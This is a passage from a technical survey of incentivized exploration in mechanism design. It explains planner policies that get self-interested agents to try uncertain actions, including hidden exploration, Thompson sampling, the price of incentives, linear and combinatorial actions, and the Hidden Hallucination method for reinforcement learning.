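For action 2 in the example, the segments of agents 2 to 5 end at 0.167, 0.417, 0.792 and 1. For action 3, the segments of agents 3 to 7 end at 0.111, 0.259, 0.457, 0.720 and 1. If y is 0.5, agent 4 explores action 2, and agent 6 explores action 3 if action 2 has failed. If y is 0.9, agents 5 and 7 do so instead. For every y, the explorer of action 3 comes after that of action 2, so no agent has to explore both. If the default's reward is +1 or −1, the planner never needs y.

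The order holds because the share of action 3's exploration completed after any agent is never larger than the share of action 2's completed one agent earlier. For example, 79 per cent of action 2's exploration is complete after agent 4, while 46 per cent of action 3's is complete after agent 5. Action 3 lags because it starts later and its lower chance of success makes its exploration probabilities grow more slowly.

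The appendix on the general case states a stronger inequality, that agent t + 1 explores the next action with probability at most agent t's probability of exploring the current one times the chance that the current one fails. This is false at the end of an action's exploration. For example, agent 6 explores action 3 with probability 0.119, which exceeds the bound of 0.75 × 0.125 ≈ 0.094. The error is harmless because the order of exploration depends only on the running totals.

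### Why no other policy does better

Under this policy the planner explores the actions in order of prior mean and finishes as early as the agents' incentives allow. The policy is this fast because exploration makes further exploration easier. Suppose a rival policy asks agent 3 for fewer blind trials of action 2. Agent 4 is then less likely to be hearing about a success, so agent 4 accepts fewer blind trials as well, and so does every agent after it. At every place in line, Cohen and Mansour's planner is therefore at least as likely as the rival to know each action's reward.

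The same holds for all the actions at once, because the limit on blind trials of one action does not depend on how much agents have explored the others. The planner can therefore reach the limit for every action without a trade-off, as long as no agent has to explore two actions at the same time, which the single random number ensures.

This comparison covers only competing policies that make the same recommendations wherever the planner and the agent agree on the best action. Cohen and Mansour consider it evident that an optimal policy does this.

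Fast exploration maximizes social welfare only if enough agents remain to benefit. A blind trial of action j lowers one agent's expected reward by 1 − 2pⱼ and gives every later agent at least pⱼ on average. In the example, the gains make up for the loss once two more agents follow a trial of action 2, or three follow a trial of action 3. Cohen and Mansour prove that their policy is optimal if the number of agents T is at least 1/p + n − 1, rounded up, where p is the success chance of the last action and n is the position of the last agent who might explore it. In the example, that is 5 + 7 − 1, or 11 agents.

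In a shorter line the planner keeps the same probabilities but drops the trials that come too late to pay. It asks agent t for a blind trial of action j only if

(T − t) · pⱼ ≥ 1 − 2pⱼ.

With eight agents, exploring action 3 is worthwhile only if at least three agents come after the explorer, so only agents 3, 4 and 5 can explore it. The total probability that one of them does is 0.206 instead of 0.45. All four possible explorers of action 2 still have enough agents after them. With ten agents, the latest possible exploration is agent 7 trying action 3, which exactly breaks even.

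### A default that can pay any amount

Cohen and Mansour extend the result to a default whose reward can be anything between −1 and +1, while the other actions still pay −1 or +1. The best policy then gives each action its own set of thresholds. Suppose that the default's reward is equally likely to be anything in that range, and that the other two actions are as before. Each agent tries an action for the first time if the default's reward lies between the previous agent's threshold for that action and its own:

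| | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 | Agent 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for action 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1 | | |
| Threshold for action 3 | | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1 |

As with two actions, an action's first threshold makes the default's average reward below it equal to the action's prior mean. Below 0, for instance, the default averages −0.5. Each later threshold c′ follows from the previous one, c, by balancing gain and loss:

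pⱼ · E[ 1 − R₁, counted only when R₁ ≤ c ] = E[ R₁ − mⱼ, counted only when c < R₁ ≤ c′ ].

If the default's reward is 0.3, agent 3 tries action 2, and agent 5 tries action 3 if action 2 failed. Each agent's threshold for action 3 is below the previous agent's threshold for action 2, or equal to it at the top of the range, so again different agents try the two actions, and action 2 is tried first. Cohen and Mansour call this a partition policy because it divides the default's possible rewards among the agents.

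The planner doesn't need a random number here, because the default's own reward serves the purpose that y serves in the three-valued case. There, every hard case has the same default reward of 0, so the planner has to tell the cases apart by chance.

The published equation for an action's first threshold has an error from action 3 onward. It multiplies the expected gain, but not the expected loss, by the probability that the earlier actions have failed. The planner recommends action 3 to agent 3 only after action 2 has failed, whether or not the recommendation is good news, so the factor belongs on both sides and cancels. The printed equation gives agent 3 a threshold for action 3 of about −0.25 instead of −0.20. The agent would still follow the recommendation, but the planner would explore less than it could.

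### General rewards remain unsolved

These proofs rely heavily on restricting rewards to −1 and +1. An action with a reward of +1 ends the search, because nothing can beat it, and an action with a reward of −1 can be ruled out. If every action could yield any reward between −1 and +1, neither would happen. The planner could not be sure of having found the best action until someone had tried them all or the remaining ones could not beat it.

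Agents would also have more actions to compare. Someone told to try action 3 might prefer action 2, believing that it had already yielded a moderate reward. In an example from Cohen and Mansour, the first two actions are both very unlikely to yield less than action 3's prior mean, so an agent told to take action 3 can infer that the planner is probably asking them to explore. The planner would have to satisfy several constraints at once, because an agent who preferred action 2 to action 3 would not follow the recommendation, however strongly they preferred action 3 to the default.

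The order of exploration would also be unclear. When +1 is the only prize, the action with the highest prior mean is the most likely to win it. With general rewards, an action with a lower mean but a wider spread might be more valuable to learn about, even though agents would be more reluctant to try it.

A weaker guarantee, which predates Cohen and Mansour's paper, holds for general fixed rewards. *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) studies a planner who faces a group of agents in each round, where each agent's reward may depend on what the others do, as with drivers on a congested road. A single agent per round is a special case. The paper calls an action explorable if some incentive-compatible policy recommends it with positive probability. Which actions are explorable can depend on the rewards.

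Mansour and colleagues' planner explores every action it can currently persuade agents to try, uses what it learns to persuade later agents to try others, and continues until it can make no further progress. It then recommends the best action it can. Regret stays below a constant that depends on the prior but not on the number of rounds. They measure regret against the best average result that any incentive-compatible policy could achieve in a single round, so actions that nobody could be persuaded to try don't add to it. The policy is not designed to minimize the constant, as an exactly optimal policy would be.

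There seems to have been no progress on the exact problem since Cohen and Mansour. Slivkins wrote in 2024 that the general solutions for incentivized exploration are only approximate. In July 2026, Chakarov and colleagues still described the known optimal policies as covering two actions or rewards with limited support. Their paper addresses another question that Cohen and Mansour left open, about agents who learn something about the past from outside sources.

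Cohen and Mansour also list noisy rewards as an open problem, even when each action succeeds or fails with a fixed probability. With noise, one trial does not reveal what an action is worth, and the planner cannot describe its knowledge with a short list of rewards. Work on that case, such as *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (2020), generally aims for low regret instead of an exact optimum.

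## Actions with noisy rewards

In the models so far, one trial was enough to reveal an action's reward. Most real choices are noisier. A good restaurant sometimes serves a bad meal, and a patient may recover on the worse of two drugs. When rewards vary around an action's mean, the planner must find many agents willing to try the action before it can judge it.

Threshold policies rely on a single trial of action 2 to reveal its worth, so they do not work when rewards are noisy. Kremer and colleagues had only a preliminary policy for this case, which fixed the number of trials in advance and so had regret of about T^(2/3). *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) reduced this to about √T, the rate that a planner who gives orders can achieve. Its method does not find the exact optimum, but it works for almost any learning problem the planner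 might face.

### Hiding trials among good advice

The idea is to hide a few trials among many recommendations that really are the best the planner can offer. Slivkins presents a simplified version:

1. The planner recommends the default to the first N₀ agents.
2. For each later agent, the planner privately tosses a coin that lands heads with a small probability ε.
3. On heads, the planner explores. It asks a learning algorithm, which can be any bandit algorithm, for an action, recommends that action, and feeds the agent's reward back to the algorithm.
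4. On tails, the planner exploits. It recommends the action that looks better, given the data from the first N₀ rounds and all earlier exploring rounds.

Agents know ε but don't see the coin flip. An agent told to take action 2 therefore can't tell whether the planner is experimenting or has good evidence for action 2. If ε is small enough, good evidence is the more likely explanation, or at least the one that matters more to the agent's decision, so the agent follows the recommendation.

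### How often the planner can explore

The limit on ε depends on the posterior gap G, which is how much more reward action 2 is expected to give than the default, given the planner's data. G⁺ is the average of max(G, 0) over all the data the planner might have seen. It is how much an agent would gain over the default, on average, if the planner always exploited. Since G averages m₂ − m₁, min(G, 0) averages −(G⁺ + m₁ − m₂).

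The agent will follow a recommendation of action 2 if G, counted only when the planner makes that recommendation, has a positive average. The agent can use G in place of the true difference in means because the recommendation depends only on the planner's data and on random draws that have nothing to do with the rewards. Two kinds of round contribute to this average:

- When the planner exploits, it recommends action 2 exactly when G is positive. This contributes (1 − ε)G⁺.
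- When the planner explores, the algorithm might pick action 2 on any data. In the worst case it does so whenever G is negative and never when G is positive, which contributes −ε(G⁺ + m₁ − m₂).

The sum is positive if

ε < G⁺ / (2G⁺ + m₁ − m₂).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the denominator is at most 3, and any ε below G⁺/3 is small enough. Slivkins states the lemma in this simpler form.

Suppose the default's mean is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, action 2 has a prior mean of 0.4, and N₀ is so large that the planner knows the default's mean almost exactly. The default's mean is below 0.4 with probability 0.4, and then by 0.2 on average, so G⁺ is 0.08. Under the simple bound, the planner can explore with a fraction of agents below 0.027, or about one in 38. The exact inequality raises the limit to 0.08/0.26 = 0.31, or nearly one in three. This limit is still cautious because it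 covers an algorithm that picks action 2 only when it looks worse. If the algorithm picks action 2 in every exploring round, exploring lowers the agent's reward by only 0.1 on average, and the limit rises to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

Noise lowers these limits, because a few trials say less about the default. Suppose each try either succeeds, paying 1, or fails, paying 0, and the default's success rate has the same uniform prior:

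| Trials of the default before exploring starts | 1 | 2 | 8 | 98 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G⁺ | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| Largest ε, simple bound | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Largest ε, exact inequality | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

A single trial of the default is enough to start. If it fails, the default's estimated reward falls from 0.5 to one third, below the 0.4 expected from action 2.

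The original paper uses groups of agents instead of a coin. After an initial run of the default, the planner picks one agent at random from each group of L to try action 2, and recommends the action it thinks is best to the others. Agents follow the recommendations if L is at least 1 + (m₁ − m₂)/G⁺, where G⁺ is computed from some number of default trials no larger than L. In the example, two trials give 1 + 0.1/0.05 = 3, so groups of three are large enough. To collect 100 trials of each action, the planner needs 100 agents for the default and then 100 groups of three. Agents in those groups expect to gain about 0.02 over the default, compared with about 0.08 if the planner never explored.

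### Why a safe share stays safe

The limit on ε never tightens as exploring rounds add to the planner's data, because G⁺ never falls. The planner could always ignore new data and recommend what it would have recommended without them, which would give agents the same average gain. Using the data can only increase that gain. An ε that is safe for the first agent after the initial run is therefore safe for every later agent.

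In the example, suppose action 2's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.8. As the planner gets closer to knowing both success rates exactly, G⁺ rises from 0.08 to about 0.107, and the exact limit on ε rises from 0.31 to 0.34. Slivkins mentions more efficient versions of the method that raise the exploring share over time.

This argument averages over all the histories that might have happened. In some histories, the default has done so well that no informed agent would choose action 2. Agents still follow the recommendation because they do not know which history they are in. If the planner published its results every month, agents who arrived after a good month for the default would refuse to explore. Mansour and colleagues therefore have the planner tell each agent only a recommendation.

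### What hiding costs

The learning algorithm sees only the rewards from its own rounds, so it behaves exactly as it would if it were running alone with fewer agents. If N is the number of exploring rounds, Slivkins gives the guarantee

Regret(T) ≤ N₀ + (1/ε) · E[ regret of the algorithm over N rounds ],

with regret averaged over the prior. When the planner exploits, it chooses the best-looking action on at least as much data as the algorithm has, so the agent expects at least as much as in an exploring round. There are about 1/ε rounds for each exploring round, and the extra ones are no worse on average, so total regret is at most 1/ε times the algorithm's own.

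The 1/ε multiplier is less severe than it looks, because the algorithm runs for only about εT rounds. If its regret over N rounds is about √N, the bound becomes √(T/ε). With ε at 0.3, this is about 1.8 times the regret of a planner who gives orders. The lemma's simple bound on ε is convenient for proofs, but using it raises the ratio to about six.

These factors depend only on the prior, but can be very large when the default is hard to discredit, and can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, avoids the multiplier if it starts with enough trials of each action. Mansour and colleagues give a second policy that needs only limited knowledge of the prior and whose regret bound holds for every value of the means. The bound is a constant plus the usual bandit rate, so regret grows only like log T when one action is clearly better.

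Because the planner can use any learning algorithm, it can pursue other goals in the exploring rounds, such as searching for the worst treatments so that a regulator can ban them. The algorithm can also use information about the agent that both the planner and the agent know, such as a patient's age or medical history.

Medical trials were one of the paper's motivations. People who volunteer for a trial, or join for the money, may differ from the patients who will later use the drug, whereas hidden exploration picks its test subjects at random from everyone who asks for advice. According to the paper, informed consent rules do not require investigators to reveal the results of a trial in progress, and revealing them can damage the trial. The paper describes this application as highly idealized. The guarantee would also be uncomfortable to explain to a patient, because it promises a good result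 on average before the random draw, while the planner may already have data showing that the treatment it recommends to that patient is the worse one.

### When no policy can get action 2 tried

The method needs G⁺ to be positive after some finite number of default trials, which means that some possible run of default results must make action 2 look better than the default. If indifferent agents take the default, this condition is necessary for any method to get action 2 tried. Until somebody tries action 2, the planner has data only from default trials. If no such data can make action 2 look better, recommending it can't convince an agent that it is better, so each agent in turn refuses.

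When the two means are independent, the condition is that the default's mean has some chance of being below m₂, as it was for fixed rewards. Enough trials of the default will bring the planner's estimate of its mean close to the true value, and noise only delays this.

When the means are related, the condition can fail even though action 2 is often better. Suppose the default's mean is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and, whatever it is, action 2's mean is equally likely to be 0.1 higher or 0.3 lower. Every trial of the default then moves the estimates of both actions by the same amount, so G stays at −0.1. No policy can get anyone to try action 2, and because it is better by 0.1 half the time, agents lose 0.05 each on average. If the two means were independent, with the same averages of 0.5 and 0.4, the default's mean would be below 0.4 a quarter of the time, and the planner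 could explore.

With more than two actions, agents compare each recommendation with more alternatives. Mansour and colleagues handle this by having the planner test the actions in order of prior mean. The planner first collects trials of the default, then hides trials of action 2 among recommendations of the default or action 2, whichever looks better so far. It then hides trials of action 3 among recommendations of the best action so far, and so on. This works if, after enough trials of the earlier actions, the next one has some chance of looking better than all the others by a clear margin. Independent priors meet this condition when every mean could lie anywhere in the same interval, the prior means all differ and rewards are bounded. So the planner can learn at nearly the best rate with several general actions, even though nobody knows the exact optimum for them.

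### Agents who affect one another

A navigation app with many users must also account for congestion, since a quiet road becomes busy if the app sends everyone there. In *Bayesian Exploration*, by Mansour and colleagues, a group of agents arrives each round and the planner privately recommends an action to each. An agent follows its recommendation if doing so is best for it, assuming the others follow theirs. The planner now explores joint actions, each consisting of one action per agent.

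Private recommendations give the planner a new way to persuade agents, because agents do not know what the others were told. Suppose an app recommends roads to two drivers. The main road always pays 0.5, and the side road pays 0.8 to a driver who has it to himself. If both take the side road, each gets 0.8 if it is wide and 0 if it is narrow, and the chance that it is wide is 0.3. The app can find out whether it is wide only by sending both drivers there. If it told them both that it was doing so, each would expect 0.24, and at least one would switch to the main road.

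Instead, the app can choose with equal probability between sending both drivers to the side road, only the first, and only the second. A driver told "side road" then shares it with the other driver half the time, and his expected reward is 0.52, so he goes. A driver told "main road" knows that the other is on the side road, so he takes the main road. The app can therefore test the side road in the first round, before it has any data.

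Some joint actions remain out of reach. Whether a joint action is explorable, so that some incentive-compatible policy might recommend it, can depend on the state, which is everything unknown about the game. The model allows finitely many states. The planner finds and tries all the explorable joint actions in phases:

1. For each joint action and each set of data the planner might hold, it calculates the highest probability with which an incentive-compatible policy could recommend that joint action on those data. This is a linear program, a standard and efficiently solvable kind of optimization.
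2. It averages the resulting policies. An average of incentive-compatible policies is itself incentive-compatible, and this one recommends everything that is currently explorable with positive probability.
3. It runs the averaged policy over a block of rounds, reserving a randomly chosen round for each explorable joint action. Agents in every round face the same probabilities as under the averaged policy, so they follow.
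4. It adds what it learned to its data and starts the next phase.

Extra data can only enlarge the set of explorable joint actions, because the planner can always ignore them.

In a small example from the paper, with one agent per round, one phase makes the next possible. The default pays 1/2 or 1, and action 2 pays 0 or 1, all with equal probability. Agents follow the planner's recommendation when indifferent. Agent 2 will try action 2 only if the default paid 1/2. The planner can get agent 3 to try it even if the default paid 1, although the paper concludes that nobody ever can in that case. With probability 1/4, the default paid 1/2 and agent 2 found that action 2 pays 1, so agent 3 gains 1/2 by following the recommendation. The planner can use that gain to have agent 3 try action 2 up to half the time when the default paid 1.

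The mistake affects the policy, which stops after as many phases as there are joint actions. Here it stops after two phases, but trying action 2 in every state takes three. The missing trial is harmless in this example because no action can earn more than 1. If the default's higher reward were 0.8 instead, stopping early would lose 0.05 per agent indefinitely. Allowing as many phases as the number of joint actions times the number of states fixes this, since every phase that makes progress adds at least one joint action in at least one state. The regret bound is then larger but still constant.

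With noisy rewards, the planner repeats each phase until it can tell from the average rewards which state fits them best. Its estimate can still be wrong, but a small chance of error does not change what agents do if they prefer their recommended actions by some margin δ. Regret against the best policy that maintains such a margin grows like log T, and the paper proves that no policy can improve on this rate in general, even with one agent per round and two actions. The planner does not need to know the noise distribution.

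The planner in this model can have any goal, including one that conflicts with the agents' interests. With one agent per round, incentive compatibility guarantees each agent at least the default's expected reward. Games have no such guarantee, and the planner could leave agents worse off on average than in the worst equilibrium they would reach on their own.

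## Large sets of actions and the price of incentives

Hidden exploration multiplies the planner's regret by a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of actions, which is a serious problem for a platform with thousands of products. In *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, Mark Sellke and Aleksandrs Slivkins study how much of this loss is unavoidable. They define the price of incentives as the performance the planner gives up because agents must be willing to follow its recommendations. Their model has K actions with independent priors, and each trial yields a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. They find that the planner can confine the loss to the early agents in the line by using a bandit algorithm that was not designed with incentives in mind.

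### Thompson sampling

The algorithm is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. For each agent, the planner updates its beliefs about the actions' mean rewards, draws one set of means at random from those beliefs, and recommends the action that is best in the draw. It therefore recommends each action with the probability that the action is best, given the data.

In the earlier example, the default's mean is uniform between 0 and 1 and action 2's is uniform between 0 and 0.8. Before any trials, Thompson sampling recommends action 2 to 40 per cent of agents. An agent who gets this recommendation learns nothing from it, because the planner has no data. The agent still expects 0.4 from action 2 and 0.5 from the default, so it refuses.

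Now suppose the planner has one trial of each action:

| Default's trial | Action 2's trial | Probability | Expected reward of default | Expected reward of action 2 | Chance of recommending action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.533 | 0.320 |
| Success | Failure | 0.30 | 0.667 | 0.311 | 0.142 |
| Failure | Success | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.747 |
| Failure | Failure | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.311 | 0.480 |

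The planner still recommends action 2 to 40 per cent of agents, but the recommendation is now informative because the planner makes it more often when the default has failed. An agent told to take action 2 expects 0.430 from it and 0.422 from the default, so the agent follows the recommendation. In three of the four rows, action 2 looks worse than the default, so recommending it there is exploration.

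With independent priors, once Thompson sampling is BIC for one agent, it is BIC for every later agent, whatever the planner does in between. An action's estimated reward and its chance of being the best move together, with a success raising both, so the average advantage of following a recommendation never falls as data accumulate. One trial of each action is therefore enough for every agent in this example. If all actions have the same prior mean, no initial trials are needed.

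### How many trials it needs

For the general case, Sellke and Slivkins prove that Thompson sampling is BIC once the planner has

N = C · log(1/δ) / ε²

trials of each action, where C is a constant. To find ε, take any two actions and compute how much the first beats the second on average, counting zero when it does not. The smallest such figure over all pairs is ε. The smallest prior probability that any given action is the best of all is δ.

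If the planner knew the true means, Thompson sampling would always recommend the best action, and an agent told to take it would gain at least ε over any particular alternative. After N trials, the planner's estimates are off by about 1/√N, which must be small compared with ε. The error can be larger than usual in the rare cases where an unpromising action is the best one, and this adds a factor of log(1/δ).

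In the example, ε is 0.107 and δ is 0.4, so the formula gives about 80 times an unspecified constant, although one trial is enough. The formula is more useful for showing how N grows with K. If the priors come from a fixed, finite list, N grows at most in proportion to K. For Beta priors that are not too concentrated, it grows only like log K, because even the least promising action keeps a reasonable chance of being the best. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a platform could buy these trials. For instance, it could charge each new restaurant an entry fee to subsidize its first customers, and the fee would need to grow only like log K.

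If the planner needs T₀ agents to collect the trials, its total regret is at most T₀ plus the regret of ordinary Thompson sampling, which is about √(KT). T₀ depends on the prior but not on the total number of agents, T.

The planner must fix T₀ in advance. If it switched to Thompson sampling as soon as it had enough data, the timing could depend on how well the actions had performed. An agent who knew its place in line could then infer more from the recommendation than the planner intended to reveal, and might not follow it.

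### Collecting the trials

That leaves the cost of the initial trials. Sellke and Slivkins collect them with a policy called Exponential Exploration, which takes the actions in order of prior mean and works in phases of N agents. For each new action j, it proceeds as follows:

1. The planner looks for a case in which the earlier actions' first few trials all failed. Action j then looks best, so agents are glad to try it. Such cases are rare, but the goodwill they create lets the planner run a blind phase of trials of action j with some small probability p, whatever the true rewards are.
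2. In each later phase, if agents have already explored action j, the planner uses the results to recommend it only when it looks good. This gives agents an average gain of λ from being told to take action j.
3. If agents have not yet explored action j, the planner runs a new blind phase with a small probability. It sets this so that the overall chance of a new blind phase is λp.
4. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a blind trial costs an agent at most 1. The expected loss is at most λp, which the expected gain from step 2 covers. The planner repeats steps 2 and 3, and p grows by a factor of 1 + λ each time until it reaches 1.

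Cohen and Mansour's policy speeds up in the same way. If p starts at one in a million and λ is 0.05, the planner needs 284 phases. Hidden exploration, which relies only on rare good news, would need on the order of a million agents for each trial.

The chance that all the earlier actions fail can shrink exponentially with K. Because p also grows exponentially, starting that small adds only about K phases, up to factors that depend on the prior. For well-behaved priors, the planner therefore needs about K³ agents, the product of K actions, N ≈ K trials per action, and about K growth phases per action. A refined version for the same priors goes through the growth phases for only one action, chosen at random, and the number of agents it needs is linear in K for any given number of trials.

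### When the price is exponential

Strong beliefs are expensive to overcome. The lower bound in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* comes from a short argument. Every agent who takes action j must expect it to be at least as good as any alternative q. At best, the planner has one agent try j when it is worse than q, and all T agents take it when it is better. Adding up over the line gives

T ≥ E[ max(μ_q − μⱼ, 0) ] / E[ max(μⱼ − μ_q, 0) ].

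Suppose the priors on the means of the default and action 2 are bell curves centred on 0.6 and 0.4. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the planner needs at least 41 agents to guarantee a single trial of action 2. This minimum rises to about 4,100 agents at a standard deviation of 0.05, and to more than four billion at 0.025. Sellke and Slivkins show that, for priors of this kind, the number of agents needed is exponential in 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation. They also show that their policy is within a polynomial factor of the best possible, unless σ is extremely small.

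The cost is much lower if agents have strong beliefs about only one action, as when doctors know an established drug well and a new one hardly at all. For two actions with Beta priors, the exponential part of the cost then depends only on the weaker belief. The cost does not fall in this way when agents have strong and clearly different beliefs about two or more actions.

The number of agents the planner needs can also grow exponentially with the number of actions. The alternative q in the lower bound can be a random choice among the other actions. Suppose those actions have independent means, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while the new action's mean is always between 0.3 and 0.4. When there are many other actions, the average of their means is almost certainly close to 0.5, so an agent who picks one of them at random can expect about 0.5. To guarantee a trial of the new action,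 the planner needs at least 24 agents when there are 10 other actions and more than 75,000 when there are 100.

For a finite list of possible priors, the price of incentives is polynomial in K if every action has some chance of a mean above the highest prior mean on the list. If some action's mean can never get that high, the price is exponential for some sets of actions drawn from the list. Priors that allow any mean between 0 and 1 always fall in the polynomial case. The new action in the example falls in the exponential case, although it would rarely be worth finding.

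### Actions that share features

Independent priors are unrealistic for large catalogues, because a guest who likes one quiet hotel near the station will probably like another. In a linear model, each action has d features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights shared by all actions. Trying one hotel then gives the planner information about all the others, so the loss from incentive constraints may depend on d rather than on the number of hotels.

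*Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023) shows that Thompson sampling works here too, after a number of initial trials polynomial in d. These trials must leave no combination of features nearly untested. The theorem also requires that no two actions be too similar and that the prior on the weights be spread evenly over a convex region that surrounds zero and isn't too thin in any direction. Sellke's proof uses facts about the geometry of convex regions in place of the independence that the proof for independent actions relies on.

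When rewards depend on shared feature weights, agent 2 may reject a Thompson sampling recommendation even if all actions have equal prior means, which cannot happen with independent actions. Suppose there are two features, both weights have standard normal priors, and the actions are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (1.8, 0.6). All three have an expected reward of 0, so agent 1 will follow any recommendation. But if Thompson sampling recommends (1, 0) to agent 2, that agent would rather take (1.8, 0.6). More than half the time, agent 1 took one of the first two actions, so the planner has learned only about the first weight. The recommendation then suggests that this weight is positive, which raises the expected reward of (1.8, 0.6) more than that of (1, 0). If agent 1 took the third action instead, the recommendation favours neither of these two actions.

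A more serious problem is that collecting the initial trials can take exponentially many agents. In Sellke's example, the actions form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, and only two opposite corners involve the last feature. Each of the other weights is positive on average, so a corner that combines those features has a good expected reward. With 100 features, that reward is about 0.124, while the corners that test the last feature can never give a reward above 0.01. An agent will test the last feature only after news that the other weights roughly cancel out, and the chance of such news shrinks exponentially with the number of features, d. The problem remains even if agents will accept a loss of 0.01.

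### Why a ball is easier

*Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) proves that the exponential barrier does not apply when the actions fill a d-dimensional ball. Its policy is BIC and explores every direction with a number of agents polynomial in d. Under the prior, the weights must have some chance of pointing in any direction, vary enough in each direction, and have thin tails.

The effect of a small piece of news on an agent's choice depends on the shape of the action set. Suppose there are two features with expected weights 0.5 and 0, and the planner has news that moves the second to 0.05. If the actions form a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), the best action is still (1, 0), and the agent does not test the second feature. If the actions form a unit disc, the best action points in the same direction as the expected weights, so it moves to about (0.995, 0.0995),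 and the agent tests the second feature a little out of self-interest.

Schiffer and Sellke's planner builds on this in steps:

1. The first agents take the action with the highest expected reward under the prior, which tests one direction thoroughly.
2. To start on a new direction, the planner constructs a rare signal that makes the expected weights in all the tested directions cancel to exactly zero. An agent who receives it has no reason to prefer a tested direction, and so is willing to take an untested one.
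3. The planner tells a later agent whether the resulting reward was positive or negative. When the rare signal did not occur, it reports pure noise instead. The agent can't tell the difference, so the news shifts its expectations only slightly, and its best action tilts slightly towards the new direction.
4. The planner has many agents take the tilted action, averages what they reveal about the new direction, and reports the sign of that average. This news is more informative, so the tilt at least doubles.
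5. The planner repeats step 4 until the tilt is large enough to test the new direction properly, and then moves on to the next one.

The first tilt can be exponentially small in d, but repeated doubling makes up for its size in a number of steps proportional to d. Schiffer and Sellke believe smoothness is the key property and expect the method to work for other smooth shapes, though they have proved it only for the ball.

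Combining this with Thompson sampling gives low regret throughout, but with a slightly weaker guarantee to agents. Because actions in a ball can be arbitrarily close together, the guarantee is only that no agent could gain more than a small amount by deviating. Where the action set has corners, the planner may have to pay for the initial trials, and Schiffer and Sellke note that such payments are not always legal or ethical.

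### Combinations of items

Some platforms recommend bundles, such as a playlist, an outfit or a route made of road segments. Choosing 10 songs from 50 gives about 10 billion possible playlists, too many to treat each one as a separate action. But a listener's reaction to a single song is informative about every playlist that contains it.

Hu, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration*, assume that the planner sees a separate reward for each item and that the items' priors are independent. Thompson sampling is then BIC once each item has been tried a number of times that is polynomial in d, the number of items. For well-behaved priors, that number is roughly d³. Here too, satisfying the incentive constraint causes an additive loss at the start. They also prove that Thompson sampling is BIC for two ordinary actions whose rewards are related in any way, once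 the planner has enough trials of each.

Their methods for collecting the initial trials need many more agents. The number is exponential in d when all bundles have the same size, and exponential in d² or d³ in more general cases. Sellke adapts Exponential Exploration to bundles and replaces these figures with a polynomial in d multiplied by 1/λ, where λ measures how well a planner who knew the true rewards could persuade agents to accept a bundle containing a given item. If persuasion is hard, λ is small and the number of agents is still large. A lower bound has the same form but uses a more favourable version of λ, so the exact number needed is unknown. The planner can explore separate actions in order of prior mean, but items in bundles have no such natural order because an item's appeal depends on what comes with it.

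### Decisions in several steps

In all these models, each agent makes one choice. A patient's treatment may involve several decisions, each depending on how the patient responded to the last. Simchowitz and Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning*, model this with S states (the patient's condition), A actions (the treatments) and H steps. The planner recommends a plan that specifies an action for every state at every step, and the agent decides once whether to follow it.

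The planner aims to try every action in every state at every step, except for combinations that can't be reached. For example, a patient can't be recovering from surgery at step 2 if no treatment at step 1 involves surgery. A combination is reachable if some plan leads to it. When outcomes involve chance, the planner sets a threshold ρ and aims to try every combination that some plan reaches with probability at least ρ.

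With 3 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, there are 30 combinations of state, action and step, but 32,768 plans. A planner could treat each plan as a separate action and use hidden exploration, but the number of agents needed could then be exponential in the number of plans, which is exponential in the size of the problem. The planner also doesn't know which plans lead to the combinations it hasn't seen, so it can't just recommend one of those plans.

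Simchowitz and Slivkins's method, Hidden Hallucination, gets the agent to find such a plan:

1. The planner divides the line into long phases and secretly picks one agent at random in each phase to explore.
2. It shows every other agent in the phase a true record of what earlier explorers did and the rewards they got.
3. It shows the explorer the same record of actions and states, but with invented low rewards for everything that earlier explorers have already tried. It draws these from its beliefs about what the rewards would be if they really were low, so they look plausible.
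4. The explorer sees that everything familiar pays badly and chooses a plan that leads somewhere new.

An agent who sees low rewards knows that they may be invented. But if phases are long enough, it is more likely that the rewards really are low than that this agent is the explorer. Like hidden exploration, Hidden Hallucination hides one exploring agent among many, but it gives the explorer data that make an unfamiliar plan attractive instead of naming the action to try.

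The record includes only earlier explorers. Other agents chose their plans after seeing true rewards, so including their choices would reveal those rewards. By the revelation principle, instead of showing the agent the record, the planner can recommend the plan that the agent would choose after seeing it.

When rewards are independent across combinations, the number of agents needed grows exponentially with the number of combinations, S × A × H, instead of with the number of plans. Even for 2 states, 2 actions and 2 steps, with fixed rewards whose priors are uniform between 0 and 1, the theorem calls for up to eight phases of about 400 million agents each. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a planner might need far fewer.

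A planner who explores this way and then shows all its data to everyone else has regret of about T^(2/3) instead of √T. Simchowitz and Slivkins leave open whether the √T rate is possible, and whether a polynomial number of agents can explore everything.

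## A new product of unknown quality

A newly released film or song gives the planner a different problem. Everybody knows what the alternative is worth, so only the new product's quality is uncertain, and evidence about it arrives gradually from a continuous stream of consumers. Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, work out how strongly a planner can recommend such a product before anyone knows that it is good.

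A good product gives each consumer a benefit of 1 and a bad one gives 0. Trying the product costs c, which may be a price or the value of the time spent. The prior probability that the product is good is p₀. The hard case is when p₀ is below c, because nobody would try the product unprompted.

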